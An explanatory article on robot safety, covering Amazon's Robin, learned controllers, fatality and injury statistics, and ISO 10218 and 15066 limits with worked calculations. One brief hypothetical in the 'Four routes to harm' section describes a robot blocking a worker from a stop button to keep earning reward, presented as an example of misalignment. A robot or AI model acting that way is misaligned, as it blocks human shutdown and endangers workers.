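# Can programmers build robots that are safe by design and do only repetitive work?

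## What would it mean for a robot to be safe by design?

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other objects under the control of a program, without a person steering every motion. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot more formally as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". Actuated means that motors or other power drives move it, and autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on sensing and the machine's current state, without human intervention. Factory welding arms, warehouse carts and cleaning robots fit this definition, and none of them needs to be intelligent in the everyday sense.

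A common suggestion for protecting people from robots is that programmers should build only robots that cannot attack anyone and that do only repetitive work. Whether programmers could do that depends on what determines a robot's movements. It also depends on what "safe" means, and engineers use the word in a weaker sense than most people assume.

### One arm, one parcel

Robots sense, decide and move in a repeating loop. Robin, an arm that sorts parcels for Amazon, is a convenient example because Amazon's engineers have published how it works. Amazon Science's *Robin deals with a world where things are changing all around it* describes how the arm picks up one package from a heap on a conveyor belt, scans it and sets it on a small drive robot, which carries it to the right loading dock. IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) reports that Robin arms were still working in Amazon's warehouse in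 Tracy, California, in October 2026, with staff on hand for stopped machines and stuck packages.

*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot arm picks up packages. A camera above the work area points straight down and takes a colour image, while depth images record how far away each surface is. Software outlines every package and labels its type, such as a rigid box or a soft plastic bag. It then lists possible picks, each consisting of a point for the tool to touch, an angle of approach and a set of suction cups to switch on. The software ranks the picks by their estimated chance of success and chooses the highest-ranked one that the arm can reach without a collision. After the arm carries out that pick, the cycle starts again on the new scene, whether the package arrived or fell. The software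 keeps no memory of earlier picks and plans only the next one.

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, ran their tests on a six-jointed industrial arm that reaches about 1.8 metres and lifts up to 35 kilograms. They name several features as good predictors of a successful pick, such as the height of a package, the flatness of its surface and the number of active suction cups, but none that concerns people. Amazon keeps people away from the arm, called Robin, by running it in restricted areas for safety reasons, according to Vision Systems Design's *Amazon Testing Robotic Arm that Identifies Individual Products*.

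### Rules that someone wrote, and rules that nobody wrote

The middle step of the loop, the decision, can come from a program that a person wrote or from training.

Unlike Robin, other robotic arms perform a series of pre-set motions, according to *How Amazon trained its robot Robin to sort packages* (Wessling, 2022). A person has written each step in advance, such as moving to a position, closing the gripper, turning, and opening it. Anyone with the program and enough time can read every step and work out what the arm will do next. Programmers can also write rules for choosing between actions. Typical rules for ranking picks favour large packages, packages on top of the pile, and points near the middle of a package. These rules work on ordinary piles but fail on unusual ones, and Li and colleagues write that trying to cover all the unusual ones with more rules "quickly becomes intractable".

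So they instead trained a model on records of about 395,000 real picks, about 60,000 of which had failed. The model learned to estimate which new picks would succeed.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer compares the outputs with recorded results, or scores them with a reward, and changes the parameters a little at a time to improve performance. The trained network may have millions or billions of parameters, and an engineer who inspected them would find no readable rules. A *learned controller* is control software that gets its behaviour from data or rewards rather than from handwritten instructions.

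Engineers accept this because learned software often works better. In 2025 tests, Li and colleagues kept hand-written methods for proposing picks and added a learned model that shifts and rotates each proposal slightly. Over a million picks with each method, the share of missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Learned programs also need not be wholly opaque. Robin uses a deep neural network for vision, but its original pick predictor was a much simpler model, and its engineers could check which features most affected the predictor's estimates.

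Still, the difference affects what one can ask of programmers. In a hand-written program, they can search for the instruction that would swing the arm into a person, then delete it or put a condition in front of it. A learned controller has no such instruction. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) argues that rule-based systems lend themselves to formal reasoning, whereas human constraints are difficult to express directly inside large AI models because their behaviour emerges from patterns in training data. Programmers can train a learned controller differently or surround it with other software, but neither is quite the same as writing a prohibition.

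### Narrow and general systems

A *narrow system* can do one task or a small fixed set of tasks. A *general system* can do many kinds of task, including ones it wasn't built for. This distinction is separate from the one between written and learned software. Robin's pick predictor, for example, is learned but extremely narrow, since it outputs only the probability that a pick will succeed.

Robots now get their generality largely from *foundation models*, large AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that are trained on broad data and used for many purposes. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that these models learn general skills from huge volumes of unlabeled data.

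*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a robot can use a foundation model. The model can handle perception, so that the robot recognises objects it has never encountered. It can serve as the *planner*, the part of the software that decides what to do next. For example, given a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen and a list of skills such as moving to a place and grabbing an object, it composes a sequence of actions. Or it can control the motion itself, turning camera images and an instruction in ordinary language directly into robot actions. OpenVLA, a model of this last kind, has 7 billion parameters.

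Kim and colleagues observe that classical robot safety often assumes limits that engineers can fix in advance, such as a boundary that the arm must not cross. But robots with foundation models operate in open-ended settings, where how dangerous an action is depends on context.

Some warehouses, the sort of place people associate with repetitive work, now use these general models too. In December 2026 Amazon presented FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model for robots that already runs on about 500 machines in production, according to Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots que ya funciona* (2026). Amazon plans to increase that number tenfold during 2027 and has not specified which tasks the robots do. Five hundred is a small fraction of the million robots that the company said it had in July 2025.

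### Four routes to harm

A robot can hurt someone in several different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks of AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The paper covers harm on the scale of humanity, but its categories also work for a single robot with two changes. The category of mistakes needs splitting in two, because a robot's body can fail and its software can misread a scene. Structural risks, which arise from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems, can be left out here.

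In an *accident*, the machine fails or does not detect a person. For example, a worker might reach in to free a stuck package just as the arm starts its next pick. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, calls the typical industrial robot "numb and dumb". He says that when such robots hit something unexpectedly, they have either made an emergency stop or smashed through, often with no way to sense the contact. Traditional automation tries to prevent contact and relies on vision and joint positions, Parness explains in Amazon Science's *How Amazon's Vulcan robots use touch to plan and execute motions*. Vulcan, a newer Amazon robot, measures the force it exerts and backs off before that force becomes excessive.

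In a *misjudgement*, the sensors work and detect the person or object, but the software fails to treat the situation as dangerous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a soft toy on a hot stove. A program that checks only for collisions would allow the robot to put the toy there, since its arm would not hit anything on the way. It also could not tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous.

*Misuse* requires a person with bad intent. For example, someone could tell a delivery robot to ram a neighbour, and the robot could do it even if its sensors and planner were working perfectly.

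The remaining route is *harm in pursuit of the robot's own objective*. For example, a robot rewarded in training for keeping a conveyor running might block a worker's way to the stop button, because a stopped conveyor earns no reward. It would do this without being told to and without any malfunction. Shah and colleagues call such cases misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias instilled by training, so misalignment doesn't require malice.

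Real cases can involve both misuse and misjudgement. For example, a person might exploit a robot's poor judgement by phrasing a dangerous order so that it sounds innocent.

When people say that a robot "attacked" someone, they normally mean that someone misused it or that it caused harm while pursuing an objective. Most recorded injuries, however, come from accidents. A robot that could never attack anyone in this sense might therefore be just as dangerous to the people who work beside it as today's robots.

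### What engineers promise when they say "safe"

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and what counts as tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. Some risk always remains, but the guide notes that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It advises writers of standards to replace the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody reads it as a guarantee.

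Designers should also reduce risk in a fixed order. They should start with inherently safe design, which means eliminating a hazard or reducing its risk by changing the product itself or how it operates. Guards and protective devices come next, and information for users comes last. ISO/IEC recommend this order because protection inherent in the product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

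For a parcel-sorting arm, the measures in that order would be a motor too weak to injure anyone (inherently safe design), a fence (a guard), and a sign on the fence (information). The weak motor would be safest, but it might not lift the heavier parcels. Robin's restricted areas are the same kind of measure as the fence. They don't provide complete protection, because a person has to step in when a dropped package blocks the work area.

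A robot is *safe by design* if its makers removed or limited a hazard from the start, rather than only warning of it or guarding against it afterwards. But the phrase can hide three separate claims.

"Safe by design" may mean that the robot *cannot injure* anyone. This is a claim about physics, and it can be nearly true of a light, slow, weak machine, unless the machine is holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

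Somebody else may mean that the robot *very rarely injures* anyone, which takes a lot of evidence to establish. If an arm made a million picks without injuring anyone, its true rate could still be as high as about three injuries per million picks, at the usual 95% confidence. Robin arms handled up to 5 million packages a day during the evaluation by Li and colleagues, and at that volume, such a rate would mean about fifteen injuries a day. The real rate is surely far lower, but a million picks without an injury would not be enough to show that.

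"Safe by design" may also mean that the robot *does not intend to injure* anyone, which concerns its objective and its planning. A welding arm on a fixed program meets this standard because it has no intentions, but it can still injure a person standing in its path.

People who ask for robots that cannot attack seem to want the physical guarantee, but their wording asks only about intent.

### Harmlessness and repetition

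The original suggestion also contains two requests. One is for robots that do no harm, an old wish that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics made famous, and the other is for robots that do only repetitive work. Restricting a robot to repetitive work does not make it safe. A welding arm can follow one path all day and still crush somebody. A light household robot with a general model, by contrast, might do a hundred different chores without ever being able to hit hard.

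Limiting a robot to one task reduces some risks. A machine that handles only parcels will not leave a toy on a stove, and a program that only ranks picks has little scope to find ways around a stop button. Limiting the task does much less to prevent accidents.

Keeping a robot to one task is a separate problem that a weaker motor or a softer gripper does not solve. ISO defines an industrial robot as "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", so the repetition comes from the program rather than the arm. A hand-written program keeps the arm to its task until someone replaces the program. A robot controlled by a general model may be able to do other things from the first day.

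## How often do robots that do only repetitive work injure people?

Most industrial robots already do repetitive work, such as welding the same seams or carrying castings from one machine to the next, following a fixed program all day. These robots have killed dozens of people in the United States alone and injured many more, so repetitive work does not make a robot harmless. It is much harder to work out how often this happens per robot, or per hour spent beside one.

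### Three deaths

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into the storage racks where robotic transfer vehicles weighing about a ton fetched parts. One of the vehicles struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1987). Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) reports that the machine kept working and nobody found him for 30 minutes, and calls this the first robot-related death in the country.

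Accounts differ about why Williams was there. The court says he went in to investigate a malfunction, whereas the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says the robot was too slow and he was fetching a part himself. His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. Williams was in the robot's way, and neither account describes it as targeting him.

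A jury ordered Litton, the manufacturer, to pay $10 million. Litton settled for less and then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton said Ford had agreed to train its workers well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989). Lockout means cutting a machine's power and securing the switch so that nobody can restart it while someone is inside. The judges rejected Litton's claim on a point of contract law, without deciding whether Ford had broken any such agreement.

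A second death in Michigan, in 1984, is an even better test of the idea because the robot's work was so repetitive. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report by the CDC, the US public health agency, describes a robot that took a casting out of a machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and lasted about a minute. A 34-year-old operator got past the safety rail, perhaps to clean up scrap metal, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole meant to restrict the arm's movement. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. He had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a week-long course on the robot about a month earlier.

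In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a worker at a water-bottling company in Washington State, even though its sensors worked. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues explain in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* that the forklift had stopped and sounded an alarm because something was blocking its path. Investigators believe the worker bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensor could not detect him, and pulled out a piece of plastic. The forklift then automatically resumed work, and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstruction.

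Giving the robots narrower tasks would not have saved any of these men. The 1984 robot performed only 27 steps and killed the operator during one of them.

### The pattern in 41 deaths

Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), looked for deaths involving robots in the national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other records. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne identified 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017.

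Most of the deaths appear to have involved traditional industrial robots. The robot was stationary in 34 cases (83%). In 32 cases (78%), the description mentions a robot hitting or otherwise touching the person while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the deaths (59%) happened during maintenance, a count Layne treats as a minimum because many descriptions contain little detail. In 12 of the 17 descriptions that name the kind of maintenance, the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

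The way people work around these robots helps explain the share of deaths that occur during maintenance. Nobody needs to go near the arm while production runs normally, but somebody has to go in when a part jams. A robot waiting for a sensor signal can look exactly like one without power.

Limiting a robot to one task may add to this danger, because a person has to deal with anything outside that task, such as the packages that Robin drops. A more capable robot might clear its own jams, so that people would have to come within its reach less often, although it could bring other risks.

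Repetition can also make people overconfident. The CDC report suggests this was a factor in the 1984 death, because other workers had occasionally seen the operator inside the robot's working area while it was running. This is only one case, and the investigators could only infer what he was thinking.

### Cuts, bruises and amputated fingers

Most recorded robot injuries are not fatal. Sanders, Şener and Chen's *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports held by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. These accidents caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents, which usually resulted in amputated fingers and fractures of the head or torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken bones in the legs and feet.

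Milder injuries appear in insurance records. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the database of Ohio's state insurance system, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, and found 2,399 claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers independently read each description, rated how likely it was that a robot had been involved, and discussed the uncertain cases. That left 1,076 claims, or about 54 a year.

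About 85% of these were "medical-only" claims, meaning that the worker needed no more than treatment and seven days off work. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. But one claim was for a death, and six workers could never work again. Those six workers' claims made up about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

The 1,076 Ohio claims are for injuries people suffered while working with robots, and robots did not inflict all of them. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58%, including cases where a person bumped into a robot and cases where a robot struck a person. Overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine, caused another 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. In 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

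Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the Ohio claims as involving collaborative applications, which covers assembly, material handling, inspection and welding in which a worker shared a task or workspace with a robot. Many of those robots may have been ordinary industrial arms, so the figure does not show that the new "collaborative" robots, designed to work beside people without a fence, caused most of the injuries. The reviewers assigned the label from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they often could not tell whether a fence was present: 14% of claims involved a caged robot, 31% involved an uncaged one, and the remaining 55% were unclear.

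Over the 20 years, the yearly number of claims fell by 51%, and claims for injuries that kept people off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards and better technology probably helped. The timing is consistent with that, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the employers. The fall could also mean that fewer insured people worked near robots, or that fewer of them filed claims. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic interrupted factory work in 2020.

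### Why the rate is so uncertain

A rate is a count divided by some measure of exposure. The ideal measure would be the hours people spent within reach of a working robot, but none of these studies has that figure.

The number of robots is a poor substitute, but counts are at least available. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the world's stock of industrial robots at a record 5 million in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. But an American death rate can't be calculated from a worldwide stock. The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) reports that American companies installed 38,000 industrial robots in 2025, but that figure leaves out older robots still in use.

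Layne found nine deaths in the five years from 2013 to 2017. If American workplaces had an average of 200,000 robots during those years, a round number I have assumed, the rate was roughly nine deaths a year for every million robots. With so few deaths, chance alone means that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about four to 17. At the central rate, the world's 5 million robots would kill about 45 people a year, but I would not put much weight on that number, since working practices differ between countries.

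There is some evidence that deaths per robot have fallen. The number of deaths Layne counted barely changed, with seven in the first six years and then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. But yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. American installations may not have grown as quickly, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

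An average per robot also doesn't show the differences in risk that matter most to workers. If maintenance takes up 5% of the hours people spend around robots, and 59% of deaths happen in those hours, an hour of maintenance is about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work. The 5% is invented, but with any realistic figure, the technician's risk would probably still be much higher than the average.

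The counts are also unreliable. A keyword search misses any case in which the description uses another word for the robot, so Layne thinks the 41 deaths are probably an undercount. In Ohio, more than half of the matches were not robot cases. The Ohio data also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, and workers who never filed a claim.

Differing definitions make comparisons between places even harder. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, with 27 to 49 each year. Ohio averaged more than 49 claims a year, although South Korea has over four times as many people. This is probably because the Ohio study includes many minor injuries that the Korean figures leave out, not because Ohio's robots are that much more dangerous.

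American statistics may improve because the Bureau of Labor Statistics added a code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure", starting with data for 2023. Judging by its name, though, the code may not cover cases like the one in 1984, in which the robot was following its program and the failure was in how people and barriers were arranged around it.

### Injuries that robots prevent

Counts of robot injuries also leave out the injuries that robots prevent by doing the work instead of people. A welding robot spares workers heat, fumes and heavy lifting as well as repetition, but a database of robot accidents doesn't record the back injuries they avoid as a result.

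EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* describes a study of American workplaces between 2005 and 2011, in which an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers. That would be 12 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers, or about nine for every added robot, which seems too many to credit to the robots alone. Factories that buy robots probably change other things at the same time. The American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* adds that most of the avoided injuries would have involved days away from work, restricted duties or job transfers, and that the researchers found no effect on more severe injuries.

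So repetitive robots may well make factories safer overall. They can do that and still kill some of the people who maintain them.

### What would have prevented the deaths

For traditional industrial robots, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and, during any non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking it out. This advice is based on investigations of deaths rather than a controlled comparison, but a robot without power cannot start its next cycle. Lockout would very probably have prevented the 1984 death, and an emergency stop would very probably have prevented the 2015 death.

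Both measures depend on people using them. The Michigan operator got past the rail even though he knew he was not supposed to enter. His employer later replaced the rail with a chain-link fence, which is harder to climb over or duck under. Sanders and colleagues also call for collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet, since one that detects only whole bodies could miss a finger.

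Lockout also can't be used for jobs that need the power on. A technician teaching an arm a new path, for example, often has to move it and watch what it does. The CDC report cites early surveys in Japan and Sweden, which found that the largest share of robot injuries happened during programming or repair. For work done with the power on, the protection has to come partly from the robot itself, for example from limits on its speed and force.

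## How do engineers limit the injury a robot can do?

Engineers limit injuries mainly by limiting how much a robot weighs, how fast it can move near a person, and how hard it can press. These limits apply whatever the robot's task is, so they come closer than anything else in robotics to making a robot that cannot attack anyone. They work well for an arm bolted to the floor, but less well if the arm holds something sharp, and some of them don't work for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

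### Remove the hazard, then guard it, then warn

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, puts safer design first, then guards, then warnings and instructions, as the ISO/IEC guide does. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the same kinds of protective measures for industrial robots.

The order would have mattered in the 1984 death in Michigan. The employer had provided a guard (the rail) and information (the operator's training), but the robot pinned the operator against a steel pole within the arm's reach. A designer following ISO 12100 would have first looked for places where the arm could trap somebody, and might have moved the pole or limited the arm's travel with stops inside its joints. Neither change would have relied on the operator staying behind the rail.

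### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. In February 2025 ISO published the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* is for manufacturers and covers the robot alone, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, program and the objects it handles. A manufacturer often doesn't know whether a customer will fit an arm with a suction cup or a saw, so the manufacturer alone cannot make the finished machine safe.

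For the same reason, the new 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and applies the word "collaborative" only to applications. Companies sell light arms as "collaborative robots" or "cobots" for work beside people without a fence, and a buyer could easily conclude that such an arm is safe in itself.

Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots led the group behind the revision. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she explains that the biggest conceptual change was to spell out requirements that careful readers previously had to infer. The new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition. A safety function is a part of the control system that reduces risk, such as an emergency stop, a monitored speed limit, or a limit on how far the robot travels while braking. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements,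 since an intruder who could change a robot's speed limit could make it dangerous.

The revision also sorts industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has to meet three conditions, which Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out:

- its moving parts weigh 10 kg or less
- its tool cannot move faster than 250 mm per second
- it cannot exert more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of potatoes

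Every other industrial robot is Class II, which IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* expects to include the vast majority.

An arm belongs in Class I only if it would stay within the class's limits with its safety functions out of action. A strong arm that moves gently only because its software restrains it belongs in Class II. People who ask for robots that *cannot* hurt anyone are asking for something like Class I, and the limits show how much they would have to give up. A Class I arm could sort small parts or hold a camera, but it couldn't do the job of Robin, which uses an arm that lifts up to 35 kg.

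The standard (ISO, 2025) also excludes military and police robots, consumer products, and any use where the public has access, which leaves out many of the robots people worry about most. Within factories, it covers intended use and misuse that the company installing the robot could reasonably foresee, but it isn't meant to stop someone from building a weapon.

ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union listed both parts of the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so the machine of a company that follows them is now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

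### How reliable a safety function has to be

A speed limit is only useful if the circuit that enforces it works. Engineers grade safety functions by *performance level*, a letter from a to e, under another standard, ISO 13849-1. Each letter corresponds to a range of probabilities that the function will have a dangerous failure in a given hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a switch jams and can no longer cut the motor's power.

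Performance level d means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. At the worse end of that range, a robot running day and night would have one such failure every 114 years on average.

Level d makes dangerous failures rare for any one robot, but they add up across many robots. If all 5 million industrial robots in the world ran for 4,000 hours a year and each relied on one safety function at level d, there would be between 2,000 and 20,000 dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because an injury would also require someone to need the function before anyone noticed the fault.

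The 2011 edition generally required safety functions to meet level d and to be designed so that no single fault could disable them, which usually means using two independent circuits. Ferraro and colleagues report that, for Class II robots, the new Part 1 also accepts a single circuit that the system tests regularly, provided that the dangerous failure rate is below 4.43 per ten million hours.

Part 2 now gives each function its own default level. A protective stop, which halts the robot if someone breaks a light beam, for example, defaults to level d. An emergency stop defaults to only c, which allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours. The lower level makes some sense because an emergency stop is a backup that somebody has to press. Designers can use other levels if they carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

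Because Class I robots can barely hurt anyone, their safety functions need only meet level b, which allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours. But the tool may be more dangerous than the arm, which makes the weaker controls a problem. Ferraro and colleagues consider a protective stop that depends on a level b function in the robot and a level c function in its gripper. An engineer who knows only those levels can claim at most level b for the combined stop. To reach a higher level, the company installing the robot may have to add separate safety equipment, or the manufacturer may have to improve the robot's controls. Ferraro and colleagues would like research into when a Class I robot is the safer choice, since the standard does not settle this.

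A performance level also measures only how reliably a function works, and the function may be the wrong one. The forklift that killed a worker in 2015 had a working sensor, but he was kneeling where it could not detect him, so a more reliable sensor in the same position would not have saved him.

### Stopping before contact

One way to protect people without a fence is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which sensors measure the distance to the nearest person and the robot slows or stops before that person comes within reach. The engineer has to work out how much distance is enough. ISO's formula adds up everything that can close the gap between the moment a sensor should detect the person and the moment the robot stands still:

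S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s is the time the robot takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot brakes. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts braking, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that enters the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

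Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, apply the formula to the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots. They use the standard's figure of 1.6 metres per second for a person whose speed the system does not measure, which is a brisk walk. The arm moves at its maximum of 5 metres per second, reacts in 0.004 seconds, and stops in 0.1 seconds over 50 mm. So:

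- the person covers 1.6 × 0.104 = 0.166 m
- the robot covers 5 × 0.004 = 0.020 m before it brakes
- the robot covers another 0.050 m while braking

On these figures, a person could safely stand about 0.24 m from a fast industrial arm, which is closer than most people stand to each other. This total doesn't include any allowance for sensor error or a reaching hand.

However, 0.004 seconds is only two cycles of the robot's controller. A camera system also has to take an image, find the person in it and send a signal. If that takes 0.2 seconds, the person walks another 0.32 m and the arm travels another metre before it starts to brake. The delay alone raises the required distance to about 1.56 m.

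The braking figures are also too optimistic. An arm that slows steadily from 5 metres per second to zero in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 m, not 0.05 m. With that correction, the distances become about 0.44 m without the camera delay and 1.76 m with it. The 0.05 m and 0.1 seconds are limits a user can set on the UR10e, and an arm that kept to both while braking steadily could move at only about 1 metre per second.

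Slowing the robot in stages greatly reduces the distance it must keep from people. At 0.25 metres per second, with the same camera delay and stopping time, the arm needs only about 0.55 m, nearly all of which is the distance the person walks before the arm stops. Such systems therefore often slow the robot when someone approaches and stop it only when the person comes closer.

Cameras can also lose sight of a person at short range, because the person's body or the robot's arm can block the view as the person leans towards the robot. Escaida Navarro and colleagues review sensors that engineers can mount on the robot like a skin, including some that detect how a human body disturbs an electric field. These sensors typically work within about half a metre. That range would be far too short for a system with a 0.2-second delay, but it can be enough for a sensor that responds within a few thousandths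 of a second.

The calculation also depends on the assumed walking speed. If a person runs at 4 metres per second, the camera example requires about 2.3 metres of clearance, even with the optimistic 50 mm for braking. Keeping people away from the arm also does not protect them from a heavy part that slips out of the gripper at full speed.

### Allowing contact but limiting its force

Some jobs require people and robots to work so close together that contact is likely. *Power and force limiting* allows that contact but keeps it too weak to injure anyone. ISO first published the detailed limits in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps them.

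Engineers start with a table of how much force each part of the body can take and convert it into a maximum speed for the robot. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the conversion step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They model the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part it hits, with a spring between them that represents the flesh. The force on the body is greatest when the spring has compressed enough that both masses are moving at the same speed.

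Since momentum is conserved, one can work out the shared speed and therefore how much of the robot's energy has gone into the spring. The answer is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before impact and μ, called the reduced mass, combines the two masses:

μ = 1 / (1/m_human + 1/m_robot)

A spring of stiffness k under a force F holds F²/2k of energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

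v = F / √(μk)

ISO calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the whole load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load therefore has an effective mass of 15 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's figures for the body, and the speeds in the last two columns follow from those figures.

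| Body part | Force limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Maximum speed, sustained contact | Maximum speed, brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.67 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.27 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

These are slow. The UR10e's maximum of 5 metres per second is nearly forty times the limit for the face.

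Brief contact means a bump that lasts less than half a second, after which the person can move away. Sustained contact means squeezing or clamping. People can tolerate more force for a moment than for several seconds, so ISO doubles the limits for brief contact, except at the skull, forehead and face. Speed is proportional to force in the formula, so the permitted speeds double too.

The limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers there pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. Pain usually begins well before injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should have a margin of safety. But 100 healthy adults do not represent everyone, and the results are of little use for judging what is safe for a small child. The standard therefore applies only to workplaces for adults.

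A robot that meets the Class I limits can still exceed the contact limits. Suppose an arm with 10 kg of moving parts and no load hits a face at 250 mm per second. Its effective mass is 5 kg, and the formula gives a force of about 105 newtons, well above the 65 allowed. The 50-newton condition for Class I seems to limit how hard the arm can clamp a person, as Ferraro and colleagues interpret it, so it does not rule out a harder blow. A company installing a Class I robot still has to do a risk assessment.

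### Are the limits too strict or too lax?

Engineers disagree about the ISO/TS 15066 speed limits. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) calls them "severely conservative". One reason it gives is that the ISO calculation uses half the robot's moving mass, which is often much more than the mass a person would actually feel. That mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Another is that the calculation treats the collision as completely inelastic, so it assumes the robot and the body part do not bounce apart.

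Zanella and colleagues partly accept the point about mass, but add that the ISO estimate can also be too low in some postures, which would make the speed limit unsafe. They reject the point about bouncing because the force on the body peaks when the flesh is most compressed, so any damage happens before the bounce. This seems right, at least within the spring model both groups use.

They also point out that the limits may be too lax when a hand is trapped. The formula allows a fairly high speed at the hand because a hand is light and gets knocked out of the way. A hand trapped against a table can't move, so its effective mass is practically infinite, μ equals the full mass of the robot, and the safe speed for the 15 kg arm falls from 0.67 to 0.13 metres per second. ISO lowers the force limit for sustained contact but does not change the mass, so it could permit a speed five times too high.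 The operator in Michigan died from being trapped in this way, though by the chest rather than the hand.

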